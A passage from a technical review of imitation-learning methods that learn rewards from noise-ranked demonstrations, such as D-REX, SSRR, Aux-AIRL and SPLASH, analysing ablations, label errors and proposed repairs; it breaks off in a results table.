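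Chen's thesis gives a fairer comparison on HalfCheetah because it reports an average for SSRR. Starting from the demonstration that scored 188, SSRR with OP-AIRL averaged 1,286 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 217. The best of three D-REX runs scored 816. Chen could not reproduce the 973 that Brown and colleagues had reported for D-REX, and attributed the difference to variation between sets of noisy rollouts. SSRR's average was higher than that figure too, so its advantage on this robot doesn't depend on selecting SSRR's best run.

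### A table-tennis robot

Chen and colleagues also taught a physical robot arm to return a table-tennis ball with topspin, from five human demonstrations. They added smooth Gaussian noise to the arm's speed commands at nine levels, so the noise level here is the strength of the disturbance, not the probability of a random action. Even the strongest noise is added to the policy's own command, so no level naturally corresponds to ε = 1, where the policy has no influence. SSRR can accommodate this more easily than the theory behind D-REX, because the sigmoid needs only some measure of noise on its horizontal axis.

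The final policy returned 75% of balls successfully, compared with 20% for the policy trained by AIRL alone. Its returns were 32% faster than the demonstrator's and had 40% more topspin. The success rate is more convincing than the robot's speed and spin averages, which cover only ten successful strikes and leave out every miss. Hitting harder is an improvement only if enough balls still land on the table.

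## Does the shape of the noise–performance curve matter?

A sigmoid fits measured declines in performance much better than a straight line does, but it isn't necessarily the better training target. In a 2021 workshop paper, Cui and colleagues tested which parts of SSRR are necessary. They removed the curve, then replaced the sigmoid with other fitted curves, then drew curves by hand without looking at any returns. A hand-drawn straight line produced the best policies in the study. Because the study used three runs per condition on two simulated robots, it gives stronger evidence that SSRR can do without a sigmoid than that any particular curve is best.

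### Leaving out the curve

In SSRR, all rollouts from one noise level share a target. Cui and colleagues first gave each rollout its own target, the return that AIRL's reward assigned to it. The new network therefore learned to copy AIRL's reward, at least when summed over a rollout. They then used reinforcement learning to train a new policy on the network's reward.

| Robot | Demonstrations | AIRL's own policy | Policies trained on the copy | Reward correlations |
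|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,873 | −334, −273, −248 | 0.21, 0.60, 0.09 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,189 | 1,007, 1,023, 1,024 | 0.94, 0.82, 0.88 |

The HalfCheetah policies did no better than uniformly random actions, which have a return of −272 on this robot according to *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022). Yet AIRL's own policy, which was trained on the reward that the network copied, scored 1,873.

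*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) reports the same pattern in a simple maze. Policies trained alongside an AIRL reward did reasonably well, while policies trained from scratch on the finished reward did badly. This is probably because AIRL's reward only has to be accurate for behaviour close to its current policy. A new policy starts out behaving differently, and the reward for that behaviour may be meaningless. Cui and colleagues give a similar explanation, that AIRL's reward is too noisy in unfamiliar states. The copying may have made things worse, since a network that matches only the total reward can divide it differently among individual states.

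The three Hopper policies had probably learned to stand still. Hopper gives 1 point per step for staying upright, so standing still for a full episode scores about 1,000. All three policies scored within 25 points of that, each with a reported spread of less than one point. A reward for staying upright can still correlate well with true returns if the Hopper falls in many of the test trajectories.

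Cui and colleagues conclude that extrapolation needs a target based on the noise level. The experiment shows that AIRL's raw scores make a bad target, but it changes two things at once, because fitting a curve both averages the scores within each noise level and smooths them across levels. Training on the plain average at each level would have separated the two effects.

### Other fitted curves

Next, the team restored the noise-level targets and fitted three other curves to AIRL's returns: a straight line $a\varepsilon+b$, a quadratic $a\varepsilon^2+b\varepsilon+c$ and an exponential $ae^{-b\varepsilon}+c$. They trained AIRL once, generated one set of noisy rollouts, and changed only the curve. The table gives the average true return over three runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

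| Fitted curve | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (SSRR) | 1,149 (−699 to 2,419) | 1,917 (1,755 to 2,106) |
| Straight line | 821 (499 to 1,212) | 2,447 (2,174 to 2,835) |
| Quadratic | 775 (−60 to 1,259) | 1,630 (981 to 2,129) |
| Exponential | 476 (−486 to 2,237) | 2,529 (1,899 to 2,875) |

Cui and colleagues describe the curves as comparable for extrapolating beyond the demonstrations on both robots. That is fair on Hopper, where all four averages beat the demonstrations and AIRL's own policy. On HalfCheetah, the curves were similar mainly in that they were all unreliable. Only the sigmoid's average beat the demonstrations, by 64 points, and all four fell well short of the 1,873 that AIRL's policy had already reached.

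The results vary too much between runs to rank the curves. If every curve's HalfCheetah runs varied as much as the sigmoid's, it would take about 170 runs per curve to have an 80% chance of detecting a 500-point difference. Hopper's runs varied less, but the straight line's 530-point lead over the sigmoid (standard error 224) is still not statistically significant with three runs each (p ≈ 0.1). The AIRL policy and the rollouts stayed fixed, so this variation must come from the later stages. Repeating the whole procedure would probably add more.

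The Hopper comparison also contains fewer distinct curves than the table lists. The line and the exponential had almost identical reward correlations in each run (0.9602 for both in the first, 0.9660 and 0.9661 in the second). An exponential with a small $b$ is nearly straight, so the fitted exponential was probably nearly a line.

### Curves drawn by hand

The last experiment dropped the fitting as well. On HalfCheetah, the team chose the parameters of all four curves themselves, so that every curve started at 1 and ended at or near 0:

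| Hand-picked curve | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 | Average true return | The three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, $1-\varepsilon$ | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 4,947 | 3,919, 5,399, 5,522 |
| Quadratic, $(1-\varepsilon)^2$ | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 2,521 | 1,423, 4,073, 2,066 |
| Sigmoid, $2-2/(1+e^{-5\varepsilon})$ | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3,376 | 2,409, 4,581, 3,137 |
| Exponential, $e^{-5\varepsilon}$ | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2,046 | 3,034, −397, 3,500 |

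These targets contain no measurement of performance. With the straight line, the target is the expected share of actions that the noise did not change, so the reward network learns to estimate how little noise a snippet contains. All three policies trained on that reward beat SSRR's published HalfCheetah score of 2,853. This weakens SSRR's case against D-REX, which rested on the claim that the size of each drop in performance matters and has to be estimated.

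Cui and colleagues infer that SSRR and D-REX can extrapolate because both force the learned reward to fall when noise is added, whereas AIRL's reward can move in any direction outside familiar states. The results fit that reading. They also make a stronger suggestion, that the critical ingredient is a *steep* drop. The hand-picked curves don't support this. The straight line has the gentlest slope at ε = 0 and did best, while the exponential is five times as steep there and did worst. With three runs each, this ordering may be luck, but it gives no reason to prefer steep curves.

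The hand-picked sigmoid wasn't a test of the S shape either. Its midpoint lies at ε = 0, so the range from 0 to 1 covers only its right half, which drops at once and then levels off. That half lacks the initial stretch where noise does little harm, which is the feature that distinguishes a sigmoid from an exponential.

The largest effect in the study was between two curves of the same shape, both straight lines. On HalfCheetah, the fitted line averaged 821 and the hand-picked line 4,947, and the worst hand-picked run scored more than three times as high as the best fitted run. Two falling straight lines can differ only in slope and starting height. With episodes of fixed length, neither should in theory change which policy is best, but in practice both can change how well a network trains. Sikchi and colleagues note that very large rewards make a policy harder to optimise, and that very small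 ones leave it more exposed to errors in its own value estimates. Scale is therefore a plausible explanation for the difference, though nobody tested it in this study by rescaling one curve and keeping everything else the same.

This doesn't contradict the evidence that a sigmoid describes the decline in performance, since a curve can describe that decline well without being the best training target. Chen and colleagues fitted curves to the measured decline of fully trained policies. Those fits involve no reward learning, so they can't settle which target to use. The 2021 experiments do test targets. They show that good policies on HalfCheetah don't require a fitted sigmoid, but they don't show that the curve's shape is irrelevant.

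The shape of the curve had some effect in a related setting. Sikchi and colleagues blended a learner's trajectories with an expert's in varying proportions and set a reward target for each blend. Learning was fastest when the targets rose a little more quickly near the learner's end of the range, so that a half-and-half blend received about 62% of the expert's target instead of 50%. Bending the curve much further slowed learning again. Those blends are averages of states, not noisy behaviour, so we can't tell from this result which noise curve to use.

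### High correlation, poor policy

Much of the case for SSRR rests on reward correlations, so it is troubling that high correlations did not always lead to good policies in the 2021 results. Of the 24 HalfCheetah policies trained on the fitted and hand-picked curves, five had negative returns, even though their rewards had correlations between 0.948 and 0.983. Across the 12 runs with fitted curves, the correlation between a reward's accuracy and its policy's return works out to about −0.12, so the more accurate rewards did not produce better policies.

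One of these failures, the sigmoid run that scored −699, has the same reported reward correlation, to ten decimal places, as a hand-picked run that scored 2,409. Either someone copied a number into the wrong table or the two policies trained on the same reward. If they did, the 3,100-point gap came from reinforcement learning alone. The other four failures don't depend on that correlation.

Other researchers have found the same with different methods. In the follow-up to SSRR by Chen and colleagues, one variant's rewards had an average correlation of 0.936 on HalfCheetah, but the policy trained on the best of them scored 573, while the average demonstration scored 803. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained rewards on six kinds of simulated human feedback and found little relation between reward correlation and the policy's performance.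 Rewards with high correlations led to mediocre policies on Ant, and some policies on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, came close to expert level although their rewards correlated poorly with the true reward.

One problem is that a correlation covers only the trajectories in the test set. A learned reward could put a hundred test trajectories in perfect order, and so have a perfect correlation, but also give a huge score to a somersault that none of them contains. A policy trained on that reward with reinforcement learning would learn to do the somersault. A high correlation can also hide small errors within the test set. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) describes two reward-learning methods that ordered held-out demonstrations better than two rivals did but produced far worse policies. The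 paper suggests that a reward can look accurate overall while being wrong about a small but critical set of states.

A low correlation can be a useful warning sign. The copied AIRL rewards on HalfCheetah had correlations of 0.6 or less, and all of them failed. In the maze experiment from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, rewards much closer to the true one yielded much better policies. But a correlation of 0.97 instead of 0.95 is no reason to expect a better policy.

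### Aux-AIRL

If all that matters is that noisier behaviour gets a lower reward, AIRL could learn this directly, without a curve or a second reward network. Cui and colleagues built such a method, Aux-AIRL, by adding an auxiliary loss to AIRL's classifier. They fix a threshold $\varepsilon_0$ and compare noise levels on either side of it:

$$L_{\text{aux}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\ge\varepsilon_0}\bigl[V_\theta(\pi_\varepsilon)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon<\varepsilon_0}\bigl[V_\theta(\pi_\varepsilon)\bigr]$$

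Here $V_\theta(\pi_\varepsilon)$ is the return that the policy with noise level ε earns under the current learned reward. Lowering this loss widens the gap in return between the nearly clean policy and its noisier versions.

Estimating all those values separately would be slow, so the team used Kakade and Langford's lemma on the difference between two policies' returns. Let $A_\theta(s,a)$ be the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much more return it leads to than the clean policy's average choice in the same state. The lemma gives

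$$V_\theta(\pi_\varepsilon)-V_\theta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\varepsilon}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^tA_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]$$

Subtracting the clean policy's value $V_\theta(\pi)$ from both halves of the loss leaves their difference unchanged. The loss then becomes the average sum of advantages along the noisier rollouts minus the average sum along the cleaner ones. If those averages are −30 and −5, for example, the loss is −25. AIRL already has an estimate of the advantage in its classifier:

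$$A_\theta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)\bigr]$$

where $s'$ is the next state, and $g$ and $h$ are two learned functions, roughly the reward for an action and the value of a state. The equation holds exactly only when the policy is optimal for the learned reward, so during training it is an approximation. In exchange, one round of training replaces SSRR's four stages.

Over three runs, Aux-AIRL averaged 2,192 on HalfCheetah against 1,873 for AIRL, and 1,454 on Hopper against 1,189. The Hopper gain is well outside the variation between runs. The HalfCheetah gain could be chance (p ≈ 0.08), and AIRL already accounted for most of the improvement over the demonstrations' 1,085. The baseline seems to have been Noisy-AIRL, because an appendix lists the same Hopper score under that name. If so, the comparison is fairer, because both methods used noisy behaviour and differed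 only in the extra loss. With one to four Hopper demonstrations, Aux-AIRL scored 21% to 27% higher than the baseline.

Aux-AIRL's results against SSRR are mixed. On HalfCheetah, its average score was higher than the fitted sigmoid's and its scores varied far less, but it scored less than half as much as the hand-picked straight line. On Hopper, it scored below all four fitted curves.

A conflict between the method's two objectives may be limiting its performance. AIRL's classifier rewards behaviour that looks like the demonstrator's, so a policy that starts to run faster than the demonstrator becomes easier to tell apart and loses reward. The auxiliary loss has the opposite effect. SSRR avoids this conflict by discarding AIRL's reward before training the final policy. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the problem but don't solve it. They also point out that a single threshold doesn't account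 for how much noise a rollout contains, and that both of their tasks reward running faster, which is an easy direction to extrapolate in.

Later work has cited the study but not repeated it. A few months after the study, Chen and colleagues suggested that their follow-up to SSRR might benefit from such end-to-end training, but they did not try it. Sikchi and colleagues, two of whom had worked on Aux-AIRL, moved on to rankings between a learner and an expert.

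## When does more noise not mean worse behaviour?

D-REX, SSRR and Aux-AIRL all train a reward that falls as noise rises, so they go wrong if performance doesn't also fall. Noise can help a policy or make no difference to it. Even a correct noise ranking can mislead, because noise doesn't produce every kind of bad behaviour and a rollout's rank may not be right for the snippets cut from it. Researchers have seen some of these failures in experiments and argued for others only by example.

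### A clone that gets stuck

Without noise, a D-REX clone always chooses the same action in the same state. If that action leaves the state unchanged, the clone repeats it forever. Brown and colleagues described this in a Breakout clone that never releases a new ball. This probably happens because the demonstrator presses the release button only once per ball. If most recorded frames without a ball show some other action, the clone learns that action instead.

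Suppose that a game has four possible actions and that the player must take one of them, releasing the ball, within the first 20 steps. The clone never takes it. At noise level ε, each step releases the ball with probability ε/4. Once the ball is in play, let the return be 1 − ε, so that every random move costs something. The average return is then

$$J(\varepsilon)=\left[1-\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)^{20}\right](1-\varepsilon)$$

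| Noise level | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of releasing the ball in time | 0 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Return once the ball is in play | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average return | 0 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0 |

The clone does best at a noise level of about 0.3. The noise ranking is right for four of the ten pairs of noise levels and wrong for five, and the remaining pair (no noise against pure noise) is a tie. With 20 rollouts per level, 2,000 of the 4,000 labels would point the wrong way on average.

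Brown and colleagues avoided this by starting their Atari noise levels at 0.02. This works better the longer the game waits. In the example, a clone at ε = 0.02 releases the ball in time 10% of the time and averages 0.09, so three of the ten pairs formed from the five Atari levels (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) are still ranked wrongly. If the game waited 1,000 steps instead of 20, the same clone would average 0.97 and all ten pairs would be right. Breakout waits indefinitely, so this solution suits it well. Because the Atari noise levels start above zero, the published curves don't show how badly the clones did without noise.

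### Clones at or below chance

Noise lowers the return only if the clone's actions beat random ones on average over the states that the noisy policy visits. A skilled demonstrator doesn't guarantee such a clone. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing capture-the-flag with two simulated boats against two others. The people won 47 of 50 games. A clone trained on the boats' basic actions (full speed ahead, steer left, steer right or do nothing) won 2 of 100 and averaged 1.86 fewer captures than its opponents.

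The recorded games allowed each side at most two captures. If the clone's test games had the same limit, the worst possible score was −2, and noise could have lowered the average by only 0.14. Nearly every noise label would then have been a comparison between two heavy defeats. Crowley and colleagues instead tried D-REX on a clone that chose among ready-made manoeuvres, such as attacking or guarding the flag, and won 99 of 100 games.

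The 2019 HalfCheetah clone also performed close to chance, yet D-REX learned a useful reward from it. This may be because Brown and colleagues trained on snippets from the original demonstration as well as the noisy rollouts. In their overview of the method, they rank the demonstration above its noisy imitations. The demonstration scored about 300 points more than the clone, a much larger difference than noise could have made.

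If a clone is worse than chance, noise improves it. This can easily happen when acting is dangerous. Suppose a robot has four actions. One does nothing, and each of the others has a 10% chance of destroying the robot each time it is used. A clone that always moves survives 20 steps 12% of the time. Choosing actions at random means doing nothing a quarter of the time, which raises the survival rate to 21%. Survival improves steadily with noise, so D-REX would rank every pair of noise levels in the wrong order.

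The Atari version of D-REX would add another error, because it ranks recordings of an idle player below everything else, although in this task an idle robot survives every time. This rule causes trouble even if the demonstrator is sensibly cautious, because the clone would then do nothing most of the time. Its clean rollouts would look almost the same as the idle recordings, but D-REX would rank the clean rollouts highest and the idle recordings lowest.

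Brown and colleagues' rule that more noise means worse behaviour suited the games they tested, and they left risky tasks of this kind to future work. Crowley and colleagues kept the rule for capture-the-flag.

### Noise that makes no difference

In their 2021 follow-up to SSRR, Chen and colleagues raised two objections to random noise. One is that its effect depends on when it occurs. If a robot is idle for the first two seconds of a demonstration, random actions then do far less harm than in the middle of a manoeuvre. Rollouts with the same amount of noise can therefore differ greatly in quality, and a noisier rollout may be better than a less noisy one.

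A noisier rollout can do better than a less noisy one without violating the monotonicity assumption, which concerns averages. Suppose that only one step in a 1,000-step task matters and that only one of four actions is right there. A perfect clone succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75ε, which falls steadily from 1 to 0.25 as ε rises from 0 to 1. But single rollouts often don't show this trend. A rollout at ε = 0.25 does better than one at ε = 0.5 30% of the time, does worse 12% of the time, and otherwise ties.

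Snippets dilute the information further. A 50-step snippet contains a crucial step in the middle of the task about 5% of the time, so in roughly nine pairs out of ten neither snippet contains it. From those pairs, the network can learn only that a steady robot is better than a jittery one, which may be harmless but has little to do with the task. Chen and colleagues argued this point by example and did not measure how often it matters.

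At the other extreme, a little noise may ruin a task so thoroughly that more noise can't make it any worse. Suppose that a robot succeeds only if it makes 20 correct moves in a row, with four options each time, and that its clone is perfect:

| Noise level | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 74% | 1.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Average number of correct moves before the first mistake | 17.1 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

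The averages are in the right order, but a set of 20 rollouts at ε = 0.25 has a 73% chance of containing no successes. Six of the ten pairs of levels, which supply 2,400 of the 4,000 labels, therefore compare almost only failures, and the order of those failures is arbitrary with respect to the true return.

Labels on failures can still be useful. In this example, a less noisy robot gets further before its first mistake, so the network could learn that progress is good even though the task gives no points for it. The labels are much less useful if the failures look alike, as may have happened with the Hopper clone when its episodes no longer ended after a fall.

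The noise–performance curves that Chen and colleagues measured have flat stretches, which is some direct evidence that performance can level off as noise increases. For the Atari games, though, they used only five noise levels, so a flat stretch may be based on just two or three points.

### Behaviour worse than random

Chen and colleagues also objected in 2021 that random behaviour is not the worst possible. Their example is a robot cheetah that should run forward. Random actions leave it jittering roughly in place, but a policy that runs backwards scores far lower. On HalfCheetah, uniformly random actions have a return of about −272. Running backwards at one unit of speed for 1,000 steps would give a return of −1,000 before any penalty for motor commands.

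Here the noise ranking can be completely correct, but it ends at random behaviour. The training data may therefore contain no examples of a robot running backwards, which leaves the reward network to extrapolate. If the network has learned that forward speed is good, it will probably give backward running a low reward. If it has learned mainly that jitter is bad, it may give a smooth backward run a higher reward than jittering on the spot. Such an error could explain the SSRR policy that scored −699 on HalfCheetah, well below random behaviour, but Cui and colleagues didn't test for it.

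Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this objection in *Imitating the Imperfect*. They point out that people who do a task badly rarely act at random, and more often have trouble with particular skills while doing the rest competently. For their experiments, they took poor demonstrations from a partly trained program instead of adding random actions to a good one. On HalfCheetah, this program scored about 4,000 and the fully trained one about 16,000. Both scores are far better than random, so the difference between them is not due to the amount of noise.

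D-REX can learn to reward a demonstrator's consistent mistakes. Suppose a demonstrator always grasps a cup too close to the rim, and the clone copies this. Adding noise makes the robot drop more cups, so the ranking is correct. But noise also makes grasps near the rim rarer, because random movements often prevent the robot from reaching the cup. D-REX treats a feature that becomes rarer with noise as probably good, so the learned reward may favour grasping near the rim. Correcting this would require examples of better grasps, which random actions seldom produce.

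Pan and colleagues also say that in more complex domains, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. The doubt is reasonable, but they give no example and did not test D-REX.

### Correct rankings, contradictory snippets

A label can be right about two whole rollouts but wrong about the snippets taken from them. Crowley and colleagues identified a case in which D-REX makes this error systematically. On Atari, D-REX starts the less noisy rollout's snippet no earlier than the other rollout's snippet, and this rule produces wrong labels when the player is losing.

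Suppose two games are equally long. The less noisy clone loses by three points and the noisier one by four, so the ranking is correct. D-REX may then take a snippet from the end of the first game, where the clone is three points behind, and one from the start of the second, where the score is still level. It would label the first snippet as better, even though the clone is losing in that snippet and level in the other.

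The share of such labels is easy to calculate if the score changes at a steady rate. The program picks a random starting point in the noisier game, then a random starting point no earlier than that in the other. A label is contradictory if it prefers the snippet with the worse score at its start:

| Less noisy game | Noisier game | Contradictory labels with the time rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
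| Won by 4 | Won by 2 | 0% | 25% |
| Lost by 2 | Lost by 4 | 31% | 25% |
| Lost by 3 | Lost by 4 | 54% | 38% |

The rule removes every contradiction, as intended, when both games are won, but adds contradictions when both are lost. In the closer pair of defeats, most labels contradict the score, even though the games are ranked correctly.

Crowley and colleagues point out that, under the time rule, no later state can have a lower learned reward than the start of the game, however badly the game is going. When they trained D-REX on capture-the-flag, its reward fluctuated so much during a game that it didn't clearly show when either side gained or lost ground. The time rule may not be the only cause. A full game can be 50 to 100 times as long as a D-REX snippet, so two snippets may show different parts of the task, such as attacking and defending, that are hard to rank against each other.

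The network can learn that losing is good only if its inputs also show that the player is losing. In capture-the-flag, the inputs include each team's number of captures, so the network can learn directly that a bad score late in the game is acceptable. In Pong, the one Atari game in which D-REX failed to beat the best demonstration, noisy clones presumably lose most of their games, but Brown and colleagues masked the score. Without it, a screen late in a lost game looks much like the opening, so contradictory labels would add confusion without teaching the network that losing is good.

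Training on snippets can also fail when the rankings don't come from noise. In the T-REX experiments, Brown and colleagues ranked Enduro games by their true scores, but a policy trained with a reward learned from short snippets scored no points. They had to train the reward on 2,000 pairs of whole games, keeping only every third to sixth frame. D-REX later did well on Enduro with snippets, so snippets can work for that game.

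### What wrong labels do to the reward

Reward learning can still work when some labels are wrong. Brown and colleagues tested this with T-REX on Hopper. They sorted trajectories by true return, swapped randomly chosen neighbours, and measured the share of pairs that ended up in the wrong order. Over nine runs at each error level, T-REX was fairly robust with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order.

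These errors were unusually mild, so that figure doesn't carry over to D-REX. The nine trajectories form 36 pairs, so 15% is about five. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking reverses only that pair, and neighbours tend to have similar returns. The comparisons between the worst and best trajectories, which give the clearest information about the task, mostly stayed correct. In the stuck-clone example, five of the ten pairs are wrong, including the one with the largest difference in return, ε = 0 against ε = 0.25.

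The errors in the Hopper test were also random, whereas those in a noise ranking are systematic. Suppose that two kinds of behaviour differ in quality and that a share $q$ of the labels comparing them is wrong. The pairwise loss is lowest when the better behaviour's learned return is higher by

$$\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

With 15% wrong labels, the gap is 1.73. With 40%, it shrinks to 0.41, but the better behaviour still ranks higher. Random errors in fewer than half of the labels therefore weaken the preference without reversing it, and more data makes the result more reliable.

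A systematic error can make nearly all the labels for one kind of comparison wrong, even if most labels overall are right. At $q=0.85$ the network's gap is −1.73, which is the same size as at $q=0.15$ but favours the worse behaviour. Recording more rollouts doesn't correct this, because D-REX labels them with the same error.

In the stuck-clone example, the ball is in play more often at every higher noise level, from never at ε = 0 to almost always at ε = 1, so D-REX's reward network might learn to give lower reward when the ball is in play. Discarding pairs of levels less than 0.3 apart doesn't help, because the ball is still in play more often at the noisier level in every remaining pair. Even if the network received the score as an input, the first training step would give the score a slightly negative weight, because the less noisy run in a pair scores 0.02 points less on average. A policy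 trained on such a reward could learn never to release the ball, like the clone.

Systematic errors also do more damage than random ones in ordinary cloning. In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025), a policy cloned from demonstrations with random Gaussian noise succeeded 44% of the time on a simulated picking task. Adding a constant offset of 0.4 to the noise reduced the success rate to 9%. This is only an analogy for ranking, because the errors were in the demonstrations rather than in ranking labels. The offset also made the errors larger, which accounts for some of the drop.

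Human rankings provide further evidence that the share of wrong labels is a poor guide to the result. Brown and colleagues trained T-REX on rankings from Mechanical Turk workers as well as on true rankings:

| Game | Human labels that were correct | Score with human labels | Score with true rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88.1% | 253 | 221 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −13.0 | −2.0 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 3,457 | 3,336 |
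| Enduro | 58.6% | 0.03 | 587 |

Which comparisons are wrong, and how much the game depends on them, probably matters more than how many are wrong. On Beam Rider, the learned policy did as well as it did with true rankings, although more than a third of the automatic comparisons were wrong. On Pong it did much worse than with true rankings, with a fifth of them wrong. Each score is the best of three training runs, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large. The paper's text says the automatic rankings were 63% to 88% accurate, but its table gives a lower figure for Enduro.

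A wrong noise ranking is also hard to detect using only the noise-labelled data. Brown and colleagues decided when to stop training on Atari by checking the network against held-out pairs, but noise had supplied the labels for those pairs too. A network that had learned a consistently reversed preference would pass this check as easily as one that had learned the right preference. Pan and colleagues' method, which sorts unlabelled actions into good and bad, has a similar problem. It can separate the two groups almost perfectly and still mistake the bad group for the good one, so they ask an expert to judge a few of the actions.

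## How can a wrong noise ranking be repaired or replaced?

Researchers have tried filtering out wrong noise labels, weakening the policy by some means other than random actions, and learning from demonstrators of differing skill without any added noise. Each approach needs information or computing time that D-REX does without:

| Method | What it changes | What it needs beyond D-REX |
|---|---|---|
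| SPLASH (2025) | Drops labels that contradict a score | A score and a success test for every rollout, and hand-written manoeuvres |
| S3RR (2021) | Handicaps the policy's training instead of its actions | A separate run of AIRL for each level |
| LEOS-IL (2026) | Estimates each demonstrator's skill | Several demonstrators of differing skill, a record of who did what, and at least one expert judgement |
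| Feasible reward sets (2026) | Limits how far each demonstrator can be from optimal | A numerical limit for each demonstrator |

The evidence for these repairs is limited. Only the S3RR study trained policies and compared their returns with those of a noise-based method. S3RR's returns were much higher on one robot and much lower on the other.

### Dropping labels that contradict the score

Crowley and colleagues designed SPLASH for long games against an opponent. The user supplies a score, which in capture-the-flag is the team's captures minus the opponent's, and a success test that gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for anything else. SPLASH labels pairs of rollouts by noise, as D-REX does, but keeps a pair only if the less noisy rollout does at least as well on both measures. For example, SPLASH drops a pair if the less noisy team lost by three and the noisier team lost by two. If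 both lost by two, it keeps the pair and ranks the less noisy game higher.

This filter would largely repair the ranking of the stuck clone, which never releases the ball at ε = 0 but does so in 72% of games at ε = 0.25. D-REX ranks all of those games below the ones in which nothing happens, and the filter would remove every such pair. The other 28% of games tie at zero with the games at ε = 0, so their labels would stay, but these would do little harm because the ball is out of play in both games of each pair.

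The filter also makes the noise labels nearly redundant. When two rollouts have different scores, every surviving label agrees with the scores, so the noise level only breaks ties. Someone who can score every rollout could rank them by score and break ties by noise level. This would reverse the wrongly ordered pairs instead of discarding them, and it would allow comparisons between rollouts with the same noise level. Crowley and colleagues did not test this simpler alternative. Noise labels are most useful when the score is coarse, as in a task where nearly every noisy rollout fails but some get further than others.

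SPLASH also trains the network to compare whole games instead of snippets, because a final score is poor evidence about any particular snippet. It keeps only one state in 40 to save computation. Comparing whole games removes the time rule that made D-REX rank the end of a lost game above its beginning. An extra loss term pushes the reward of a won game's last state above that of the starting states, and the reward of a lost game's last state below it. A smoothing penalty discourages jumps in reward between sampled states.

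The extra loss has a flaw as printed. Let $x$ be the last state's reward minus a first state's. The terms for a won and a lost game are

$$L_{\text{won}}=-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad L_{\text{lost}}=+\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Lowering $L_{\text{lost}}$ reduces $x$, but its gradient is largest when $x$ is already low. The slope is 0.95 at $x=-3$, where the constraint is already satisfied by a wide margin, and 0.05 at $x=3$, where the network's order is wrong by a wide margin. The term also has no minimum, so training could keep lowering the final reward of lost games indefinitely. Swapping the two states in the formula, instead of changing its sign, would avoid both problems. If the program follows the printed formula, the short training run of ten epochs may have kept the rewards from becoming extreme.

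### The capture-the-flag study

In SPLASH, noise changes the choice of manoeuvre but not the steering. The human player presses a key to make a boat attack, flank, avoid opponents, retreat, guard the flag, tag an opponent or do nothing, and a hand-written controller carries out the order. Two clones with the same network design learned from the same human games. The one that chose manoeuvres won nearly every game, by an average of 1.89 captures, while the one that chose basic steering actions won almost none.

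Whether a clone is good enough for noise to make it worse can therefore depend on the actions available to it. The choice of actions also affects what a reward network can learn from noise. Random steering makes a boat wobble, while randomly chosen manoeuvres make it attack when it should defend, which is closer to the mistakes that lose games. Using manoeuvres requires someone who knows the task well enough to write them.

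The team trained SPLASH and D-REX on games played by the manoeuvre clone at noise levels of 0.5, 0.67, 0.83 and 1, with 100 games per level. They left out lower noise levels and any game won by more than two captures so that they could test whether each method extrapolates to better play. In the plots, SPLASH's learned returns are much closer to the true returns than D-REX's are. In one example game, SPLASH's reward rises when its side captures a flag and falls when the opponent does, while D-REX's reward is erratic.

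This was an easy test for SPLASH, because the network's inputs include each team's captures and the filter had removed every label that contradicted the capture score. The network could do well using only the captures. Brown and colleagues had masked the score on Atari to prevent this. The better games also came from the same clone at lower noise levels, so the test did not include play beyond the clone's ability.

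The ablations are also limited. Crowley and colleagues removed the filter, the first-and-last-state loss and the smoothing penalty one at a time, and plotted the reward over a single game. Each removal made the reward noisier or less responsive to progress. They don't report how a policy trained on any of these rewards would play, or how many labels the filter removed. Their figure of 256,000 training pairs matches the number of possible pairs before filtering, given 80 training games in each of five groups (counting the idle recordings) and two boats per game.

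The team then raced real boats on the Charles River in Boston and won one game, lost one and tied one. Crowley and colleagues take these trials as evidence that SPLASH can learn accurate rewards for tasks of real-world complexity, but the boats ran the cloned policy, not one trained on SPLASH's reward. The games show that a clone of human tactics can cope with wind, current and imperfect steering. Reinforcement learning on the reward, which would test SPLASH itself, remains future work.

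### Handicapping the training

In their 2021 follow-up to SSRR, Chen and colleagues kept the fitted curve and replaced the noise. Their method, systematic self-supervised reward regression (S3RR), trains several AIRL policies under increasingly severe handicaps and assumes that a more severe handicap makes a worse policy. They tried giving AIRL fewer demonstrations, giving it smaller networks, and penalising the policy network's weights so that most of them shrink towards zero. The last of these changes the policy's training objective to

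$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(\tau)\bigr]-\lambda\lVert\phi\rVert_1$$

where $\phi$ stands for the network's weights, $\lVert\phi\rVert_1$ is the sum of their absolute values, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the handicap more severe.

The table gives the average reward correlation over five trials and the true return of one policy, trained on whichever of the five rewards correlated best with the true one:

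| Handicap, from mild to severe | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah return | Ant correlation | Ant return |
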